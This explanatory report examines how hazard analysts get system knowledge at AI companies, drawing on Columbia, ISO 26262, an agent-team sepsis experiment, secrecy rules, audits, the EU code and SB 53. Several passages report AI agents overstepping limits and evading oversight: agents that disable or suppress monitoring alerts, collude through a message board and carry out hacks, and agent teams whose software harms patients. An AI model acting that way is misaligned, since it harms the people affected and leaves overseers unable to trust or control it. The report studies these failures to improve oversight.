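The best argument for embedding analysts is that machine-learning systems keep changing. The National Academies expect a system operating in open-ended surroundings, such as public roads, to need a standing process for collecting new data, retraining and adjusting its controls whenever it encounters something unfamiliar. Each round of changes can make part of the hazard list outdated. An embedded analyst can see the changes as they happen instead of relying on someone to report them, as an outside analyst must.

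Embedded analysts may also earn more respect. The systems engineer in Martelaro and colleagues' study complained about low regard, but people can improve their reputation by working alongside their critics.

Research on AI fairness gives some support to this side. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), based on interviews with people in industry, identifies two main ways they get fairness work done across roles. One is "bridging", connecting colleagues who differ in their awareness of fairness and in how they expect to measure it. The other is "piggybacking", attaching the work to something that already exists. A hazard analyst could piggyback on code review, for example, by adding a question about new permissions. Bridging and piggybacking are probably both easier for someone who knows the team's routines, but the study is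 about fairness and did not test where such people should sit.

### Columbia and the case for independence

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), safety staff belonged to the groups that discussed the foam strike while the shuttle was in orbit, but they were "largely silent".

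The Board traced the safety experts' silence to their lack of independent funding and authority. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from NASA's space centres, so their jobs depended on the programme they were supposed to check. One person held four safety roles across the programme, a space centre and NASA headquarters, and had to independently assess their own activities.

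After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for funding.

Independence can also disappear gradually. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a shuttle safety panel that NASA set up in 1981 with members from its safety organisations. The shuttle programme first asked to send advisers, who later became members and then leaders. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired the panel. The panel no longer reviewed problems that NASA believed it already understood, including the foam. Each step probably gave the panel more technical knowledge, so supporters of embedding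 would have had good reasons to welcome it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the FMEA and hazard-reporting systems, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have sole power to waive technical standards. Warwick quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes.

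The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy's nuclear reactors as evidence that independent safety oversight works. They had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the Navy and the Air Force differ from NASA and commercial companies in many other ways, including their budgets.

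The Columbia accident is also limited evidence about missing hazards, because NASA already had a hazard report on debris strikes and had accepted the risk. An independent authority might have challenged that decision. The stronger link to completeness is that from 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle. Boeing analysed each subsystem separately, which makes it easy to miss hazards that arise between subsystems.

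### Independent of managers but close to engineers

The Board's findings also support placing safety analysts inside engineering teams. It found that system safety was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect designs. In meetings, safety staff could either approve the engineers' work without question or argue against engineers who almost always had "more information and analytic capability". More independence alone would not have made them better informed.

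Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recommend that safety staff be independent of project management "but not engineering", with a direct link to decision-makers and communication channels to most of the organisation. At NASA, safety engineers were separated from the designers because they worked within the quality assurance organisation, which had little prestige.

This advice settles much of the dispute, because deadline pressure comes mostly from managers and system details come mostly from engineers. It works less well where the two groups overlap. At an AI company, for example, the researchers who understand a model best may also most want to release it.

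### What ISO 26262 requires of reviewers

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, separates doing the safety work from checking it. Its independence levels apply to the people who check. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated guide for engineers, describes four levels:

| Level | Who checks the work |
|---|---|
| I0 | A check is advisable, and if the company does one, a different person should carry it out |
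| I1 | A different person must check |
| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior, must check |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation must check, with independent management, resources and authority over release |

Stricter levels apply to parts of the car where a malfunction would be more dangerous. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, likewise describes independence that increases with risk.

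The standard thus lets an embedded analyst write the hazard analysis while an outsider reviews it. The weakness is that the reviewer checks completeness against the standard's requirements. If the embedded analyst never heard about the refund function, a reviewer at level I3 could find every required section in place and approve the analysis. Certification staff at the US aviation regulator were in a similar position with the 737 MAX. The remedy is to let reviewers question engineers and examine the product as well as the paperwork.

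### Embedded analysts with a separate line of command

Some companies combine the two arrangements. At the companies Wang and colleagues studied, an internal safety expert kept in contact with an external expert in a separate functional safety department. The external expert provided training and shared knowledge. A manager in that department monitored whether projects followed the standards, and a moderator from a technical support department guided the analysis.

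An AI company could go further by having an analyst work with the engineers every day but report to the head of safety, who would set the analyst's pay and hear the analyst's objections. If the assistant's engineers added refunds without review, the analyst would learn of it early and could object without the product manager's permission.

The arrangement can exist on paper without working. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld call NASA's version a "weak matrix" because only a dotted line connected safety staff to the projects, and they warn that such a chart can create a false sense of security. One test is whether anyone in the safety reporting chain has ever stopped or delayed anything. Moving analysts between teams every year or two might keep them from becoming too loyal to one, though each move loses some of the knowledge that made embedding them worthwhile.

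### What naming a safety lead did for teams of AI agents

An experiment with AI agents gives more direct evidence about who should be responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight coders. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

In the main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals on the test patients, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

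Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the two least capable.

The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's advantage over a team averaged 24 points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

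The researchers then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Result in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Did not close the gap |
| Every coder is told that they are responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| All the agents share a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
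| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Modest and inconsistent help |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked on three of the five models, unevenly on the others |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Worked reliably |

The successful lead was embedded. But in another task, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped. Both leads were clearly responsible for the whole result and had the authority to act on it, whereas NASA's headquarters safety office had the responsibility but not the authority.

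The results were weaker when agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of it for only one model.

### How far the result carries over to people

People also feel less responsible when they think others could act. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Naming one person as responsible is a sensible response in any group.

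The size of the effect in Srinivasan and colleagues' study probably does not carry over to human teams. The safety lead among the agents could open every file, and the other agents had no careers, friendships or bonuses at stake. A human lead may not know that a file exists, and may have to persuade a more senior colleague. The agents also knew the safety goal from the start, so the experiment measured whether they looked for a known kind of harm and acted on it, rather than how many hazards they could list.

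The study gives human safety teams reason to try naming a lead with real authority and to doubt that telling everyone to care about safety will be enough. It applies more directly to companies that use teams of agents to write software, since they could add a lead with a few lines of instructions.

### What AI companies keep secret from their own staff

Even a well-placed analyst can't analyse a system they aren't allowed to know about. AI companies restrict knowledge of training methods and unreleased models because a rival could copy them. OpenAI's rules are the best documented. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources, describes a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or take part in conversations about it. "You either had everything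 or nothing," one person said, adding that the company had since begun giving more people access to the particular things they needed.

The rules covered speech as well as files. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff working on the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had been given access. Some of the company's internal chat workspaces required permission to enter, according to a first-hand account by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, cited in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*. French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

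OpenAI also looks for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a tool that compares a news story with internal documents and messages, then lists who had access to the information. Analysts with wide access would appear on many such lists, which might make some reluctant to ask for more access.

Much less is public about the other two companies. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind's safety framework also sets out protections against the theft of weights. Neither the announcement nor the framework specifies which employees may know how a model was trained.

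It is unclear from these accounts whether safety staff are exempt, but some information does reach them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety, security and research teams together when a model in training or testing does something worrying. These alerts show what a model has done, but for a hazard analysis, analysts also need to know what it could do and why. People who oversee the company from further away may know even less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, warns that the nonprofit meant to oversee the company may lack the staff and access to do so.

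The question matters more as companies build models they do not release, because outsiders cannot test them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it.

### Weighing a leak against a hidden hazard

Each person who learns a secret makes a leak more likely. If 50 people know a training method and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. Adding five safety analysts raises it to 5.4%.

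Now suppose there is a 2% chance that leaving the analysts out hides a serious hazard they would otherwise have caught. Excluding them would make sense only if a leak did more than about four times as much harm as the hazard. These numbers are invented, and other choices could be reasonable. A leak can also be a safety problem, since someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But the example shows why a company that counts only the risk of leaks will exclude too many people.

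An analyst who can see only some of a company's projects can check an even smaller share of the interactions between them. If a company has ten secret projects and an analyst may see five, the analyst can see both projects in only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22%. The analyst will therefore usually lack access to at least one of the projects involved when a hazard arises from one project's model using another project's tools. Someone has to see all ten projects, but a leak by that person would also do the most damage.

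One answer is tiered access, which gives analysts different kinds of detail under different conditions. The following scheme is an illustration and not any company's policy:

| Detail | Why an analyst needs it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | To draw the control structure | The whole safety team |
| Known failures | To fill in an FMEA | The whole safety team, with trade secrets removed |
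| Behaviour that training rewarded | To explain why a model might evade its limits | A few cleared analysts |
| Training code and logs | To find errors that nobody has noticed | Cleared analysts, on monitored computers |
| Model weights | Rarely needed, since analysts can test the model without copying it | Nobody on the safety team |

The third row would have been relevant to the Hugging Face incident, but permission to see OpenAI's training records would have helped only if an analyst also had time to read them.

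Cleared analysts also can't tell uncleared colleagues everything they know. They could still add a hazard to the shared list, such as "the model may look for ways out of its test environment", without naming the training method that makes it likely. The rest of the team could then plan safeguards, but they would know less about how urgent those safeguards are.

Someone also has to decide which secrets are relevant to safety. If project leaders decide, they may leave out a detail because they don't recognise the hazard, like the developer in Gogoll's example. A company could instead give one cleared analyst a list of every project, with a one-line summary of what each model can do, and let that analyst ask for more detail. Project leaders who refused would have to explain why to someone outside the project.

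## Which practices get engineers' knowledge into the analysis

Even a well-placed analyst with the right clearance needs a routine for getting system details. Without one, the analyst learns about the refund function only if somebody happens to mention it. Several routines are available, and they suit different gaps. Most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

### Joint workshops and card games

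In a joint hazard workshop, engineers from every team that works on a product go through the system with the safety team. Martelaro and colleagues, who had completed 11 interviews when they presented their work, report that people from several disciplines usually brainstorm at a whiteboard first, and then a smaller group that includes safety engineers refines the list.

Workshops are best at combining knowledge scattered across teams. If the payments, instructions and fraud teams from the refund example met, someone might notice that the assistant can pay a customer without a fraud check. The hospital studies modestly support this. The FMEA teams' maps seemed to reflect who was present, and the British cancer centre's team added a few failures to one physicist's draft.

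A meeting alone is not enough to bring out what individual engineers know. In hidden-profile experiments, where each member has some information the others lack, groups spent most of their time on what everyone already knew. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that people who take turns speaking in a group also produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Organisers can have everyone list hazards beforehand, then ask each person for something the others probably don't know. Workshops do little to stop engineers from withholding information, particularly if their manager is in the room, and the results start to go out of date when the product next changes.

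Card games are a lighter version. Martelaro and colleagues mention *Judgment Call*, which covers ethical problems in machine learning, and *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game about autonomous vehicles that Martelaro helped design. They suggest that such games can involve a wider range of people and lead to a formal analysis, but they don't report how many hazards players find. A card about who could lose money might prompt a payments engineer to mention refunds, but players who don't know about the refund function will imagine harms only from the parts of the product they know.

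### A shared system model under version control

Suppose the control structure for the shop's assistant is a file kept in version control with the code. An engineer who connects the assistant to the payment service has to add an arrow to the diagram in the same change, and the safety team receives a notice. This helps keep the diagram up to date. It also helps prevent vague descriptions, because the engineer has to name a specific command.

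Martelaro and colleagues list version control and traceability among the tools that could help with hazard analysis. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement or hazard through the system's design. Their interviews show that practitioners want such tools, but the researchers did not test whether the tools make hazard lists longer.

A shared model fails most obviously when engineers change the code and forget to update the diagram. A company can reduce this risk by generating part of the diagram from the permission settings, which also makes it harder to leave out an arrow on purpose. But some facts aren't in any settings file. In the PHASE study's sepsis example, hospital policy determined whether the software advised doctors or controlled them.

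### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, performance and limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, including how the data was collected. Both can convey details between groups that rarely talk to each other, such as a model's maker and a small firm that builds on the model.

Model cards and dataset cards work only if someone fills them in. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Around three-quarters had a section on how the developers trained the model, but fewer than one in five had one on its limitations, and about as few covered evaluation. Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 86% of the cards for the site's 100 most downloaded datasets had all the recommended sections, compared with 8% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular group, advice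 on what to consider before using the data made up only about 2% of the text.

Authors therefore tend to leave out the parts a hazard analyst needs most. Hobbyists publish many of the models on Hugging Face, so a company's internal model cards may be better. A filled-in section can also be too vague to use. Neither study measured whether better cards led anyone to find more hazards.

Model cards are also limited because they describe the model and not the product. The card for the language model behind the shop's assistant could be complete and accurate without mentioning refunds, since the model's developer doesn't know that the shop has connected the model to a payment service.

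### Rules that reopen the analysis after a change

A reopening rule prevents certain changes from going live until someone has reviewed the hazard analysis again. Chemical plants have long used such rules. In 1974, workers at a plant in Flixborough, England, bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly checked. The pipe failed, causing an explosion that killed 28 people. Since 1992, US regulations have required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to consider the safety effects of a change before making it and to inform the affected staff.

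The US rule exempts replacements "in kind", meaning parts that meet the same specification. GM's stronger ignition switch kept the old part number, so it could easily have passed as a replacement in kind. Such a rule also works only if somebody notices a change, and at Moerdijk the catalyst changed so gradually that nobody treated it as a change.

An AI product changes far more often than a chemical plant. If the shop's engineers made 400 changes a week and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 100 hours. Limiting the rule to the 2% of changes that affect permissions, payments, data sources or the model itself would leave eight reviews, which would take two hours. Software can pick out many of these changes automatically from the files engineers edit, so the rule need not depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

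A rule can still miss a series of small changes. If engineers raise the assistant's refund limit by 20% six times, the limit roughly triples, although no single increase looks important. Comparing each new version with the last one the safety team analysed, rather than with last week's, would solve this.

The US Food and Drug Administration allows a related approach for medical devices that use AI. The maker can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. The plan saves work on routine retraining, but only for changes that someone foresaw when writing it.

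### Hazard logs linked to development tools

A hazard log is a running list of hazards, the safeguards against them and the work still to do. If each entry links to the code, tests and permissions it depends on, the development software can alert the safety team when an engineer changes one of them. Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees mostly kept such lists in spreadsheets, which someone has to update by hand. One said this limited how closely they could trace their safety work as the system developed.

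*The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) reports interviews about safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The 35 risk experts interviewed came from 17 companies and organisations, mostly in Norway and Sweden. Thirteen of the 17 wanted work on the safety case to start as early as possible, but only eight recorded how it related to the product, and only three developed it continuously alongside the product. As a result, many companies did not consider the safety case when assessing what a change would affect.

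None of the 17 built AI systems, and none of the experts did practical engineering work on a safety-critical system. The study shows how rarely companies maintain these links, but not how maintaining them affects the completeness of the hazard analysis. Stålhane and Myklebust also wonder whether the people who already have the information should write the safety case, so that a separate department doesn't have to get it from them.

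Links produce alerts only for hazards already in the log. If engineers add a refund function to a product whose log has no entry about payments, the change triggers no alert. A linked log therefore also needs a rule for when to reopen the hazard analysis.

People can also hide how incomplete a hazard log is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that BAE Systems, which had prepared much of the aircraft's safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had deliberately not told its customer how many. In this case a supplier, not individual engineers, withheld the information, which anyone with access to the log could have found by counting the open entries.

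### Reading code, logs and experiment records directly

Analysts who can read the code, logs and experiment records don't have to wait for someone to tell them what these contain. An analyst could search the shop's code for calls to the payment service and find the refund function in minutes, even if the engineers had forgotten it, thought it irrelevant or kept quiet about it. Direct access is therefore one of the few practices that work when engineers withhold information. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that internal auditors in finance typically have "unfettered access" to the information, people and records they need.

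Hospitals provide good evidence that records contain much more than people report. David Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of detecting harm to patients, using 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354 cases of harm, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. The study counted injuries that had already happened rather than hazards, and staff may not have thought that all of them needed a report. Even so, a safety team that depends on voluntary reports could miss a great deal.

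The evidence from AI companies consists of single cases. Interviews would probably have missed OpenAI's rewards for workarounds and Anthropic's training error, but records could have revealed them.

Direct access to records doesn't help analysts who have no time to read them. A language model can search the records for them, with the limits described earlier. The records may also be wrong. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Analysts who rely on logs should check whether the agents they are studying can change them. Engineers who know that analysts read their messages may also move their frank discussions elsewhere.

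### Rewards and protection for people who report

One participant in Martelaro and colleagues' study had worked at a company that gave employees a bonus if they reported a potential failure and it later happened. Martelaro and colleagues mention this as an example of culture encouraging people to think about safety, but they give no figures on how many hazards it led employees to report.

Under this design, a report is worth more to the engineer if the company ignores it. Suppose the bonus is $5,000 and an engineer reports a hazard that has a 2% chance of causing a failure. The report is worth $100 to the engineer on average if the company ignores it, and nothing if the company fixes the problem. The company would do better to pay once the safety team confirms that the hazard is real and new, much as software companies pay outsiders for confirmed security flaws. But that could tempt engineers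 to save details for a paid report when they would otherwise have mentioned them in a design meeting.

There is better evidence for protecting people from punishment than for paying them. In 2001 Denmark changed its aviation law so that pilots and air traffic controllers could report most mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The accompanying publicity and training probably contributed to the increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean more hazards identified. Still, such a large increase suggests that many people had been keeping mistakes to themselves, partly out of fear.

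### Where process audits of AI came from

A company can use an audit to check whether these practices work. In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed an influential internal audit for AI that borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance. It has five stages and follows a system through its development.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they need from engineers and product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and whom it could affect | The product's requirements and the principles it should follow |
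| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin an FMEA | Interviews, a system overview and records of past versions |
| Artifact collection | Check which of the expected documents exist | Model cards, datasheets and design documents |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks in the FMEA | A working system |
| Reflection | Update the risk analysis and write the report | Help with a plan to fix the problems |

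The mapping stage brings out the most missing details. Raji and colleagues argue that developers can each make a sensible decision, such as which dataset to use, without seeing how the decisions will combine. Auditors therefore interview a range of people close to the work and look for gaps between their accounts. If a document is missing at the next stage, auditors may be able to write it themselves or require the product team to do so. All of this goes into a file modelled on the design history that medical device makers must keep, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

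Raji and colleagues tried the framework only on two invented clients. One wanted software to screen for child abuse, and the other wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. In the photo-booth case, a datasheet showed that 77.8% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, which should make an analyst ask how well the booth works for older customers. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that audits can turn into "reputation management".

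Since then, standards bodies and governments have made audits more common, though most check something other than hazard analysis. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) lets a company be certified for how it manages AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit that covers how they assess risks. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit of bias in the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it.

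### How to trace changes through the analysis

The 2020 framework includes no measure of how much system knowledge reaches the analysts. An auditor can estimate this by sampling recent changes at random from the code repository, the permission records and the list of datasets. Engineers should not choose the sample, because they could leave out the same changes they had failed to mention to the safety team.

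For each change, the auditor checks whether the safety team heard about it, whether they heard before the release, and whether anyone considered its effect on the hazard list. An analyst's note explaining why the change creates no new hazard is enough. If the sample includes the March change that connected the shop's assistant to the payment service, and the safety team last revised its analysis in February, the auditor has found a gap.

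The auditor then asks the engineer and the analyst separately what happened. Perhaps nobody thought to tell the safety team, or the engineer decided not to, or a message arrived and nobody read it. Counting gaps alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each calls for a different remedy.

If 45 of 60 sampled changes reached the analysis, the best estimate for all changes is 75%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 63% and 84%. Even if all 60 had reached it, up to 5% of all changes could still be missing. It makes sense to check every change to permissions or payments and sample only the rest, because one missed refund function matters more than 50 missed changes to a button's colour.

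In a second check, the auditor lists every tool, permission, data source and outside connection in the running system, then looks for each one in the analysis. The shop's assistant would have six control actions in the product and five in the diagram. Entries that appear only in the analysis suggest that the analysts are working from an old description.

Past accidents suggest that this comparison can reveal changes that people miss when they rely on documents and questions. Comparing two physical parts exposed GM's changed ignition switch, and comparing the 737 MAX's certification documents with the aircraft would have exposed the more powerful MCAS.

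Neither check measures the completeness of the hazard list. Analysts can receive every detail and still overlook what it means, as both antibiotic teams overlooked missed doses. The checks also miss knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's suspicion that the assistant is easy to persuade. And if a company judges teams by the share of changes they report, some will send the safety team a notice about everything, so the auditor should look for signs that an analyst thought about the change.

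### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that companies can show they comply with the Act by following it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

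The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, commits companies to a structured process for identifying risks. Companies list possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using what they know about the model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. They must always consider the four categories of risk in OpenAI's framework, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how it could happen.

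The chapter also lists possible sources of risk, including access to tools, weak human oversight and a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems. The Commission published this list a year before OpenAI's agents began using a message board to help each other. An analyst who had applied the list to OpenAI's test environment would have had a reason to ask whether the agents could communicate. It is less clear how far the code applies to a research prototype that a company never intends to release.

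The chapter includes several of the practices described above. A company must update its report on a model if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or access to additional tools, though the company judges which changes count as material. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

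The chapter gives companies a standard way to meet the commitment on responsibilities. An executive who is not in charge of research or products is responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments. Someone else provides assurance that the process is adequate. Management must ensure that these people have enough staff, money and computing power, as well as "access to information and knowledge".

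Those five words are the closest the chapter comes to giving risk assessors in general a right to system details, and they don't specify code, logs or training records. The rules are more concrete for teams that test models, which should receive relevant training data, past test results, the model's standing instructions and suitable access to the model. That access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Under the chapter, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

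The document says companies should collect information about the causes of serious incidents in advance, because by the time a company learns of an incident, that information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented." It also lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy culture.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it. But the drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter also covers models, not the products built on them, so a shop whose AI assistant pays refunds to fraudsters has no duties under it.

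### What California's SB 53 provides

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) in September 2025. The law places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

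The framework has to describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside reviewers, makes sure staff follow its processes, and handles risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't specify a method of hazard analysis or what assessors may see, but it requires companies to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised its analysts access to training logs in its framework would therefore have to provide it, which gives cautious companies a reason not to make that promise.

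Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

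According to the state, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

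Incidents that hurt nobody help hazard analysts find failures before they cause serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The whistleblower rules protect a narrow group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report.

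This protects the safety team better than the engineers who have the details, because an engineer who builds the payment connection or trains a model may have no formal responsibility for such risks. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it covers only reports of lawbreaking and excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing.

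The law does not require a process audit either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have made developers pay for annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether they followed their own safety rules.

### How strong the evidence is for each practice

Each grade below is a judgement of how well the evidence shows that a practice brings more system details or hazards into an analysis. None of the practices has strong evidence from AI development.

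| Practice | Strength of evidence | Where people tested or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint workshops | Weak to moderate: they add some hazards and miss many | Hospitals |
| Card games | Very weak: no counts of hazards found | Designed for AI and autonomous vehicles |
| Shared system model | Very weak: practitioners want one | Interviews that included AI developers |
| Model cards and datasheets | Weak for finding hazards; good evidence that authors leave gaps | AI, mostly on a public website |
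| Reopening rules | Weak to moderate: long use and lessons from accidents | Chemical plants and medical devices |
| Linked hazard logs | Weak: a study of how many companies keep links | 17 organisations, none developing AI |
| Direct read access | Moderate: records revealed far more harm than staff reported | Hospitals, with single cases from AI companies |
| Bonuses for reports | Very weak: one person's recollection | One unnamed company |
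| Protection from punishment | Moderate: reports rose steeply | Danish air traffic control |
| Process audits | Weak: worked examples and lessons from accidents | Two invented AI clients; cars and aircraft in hindsight |
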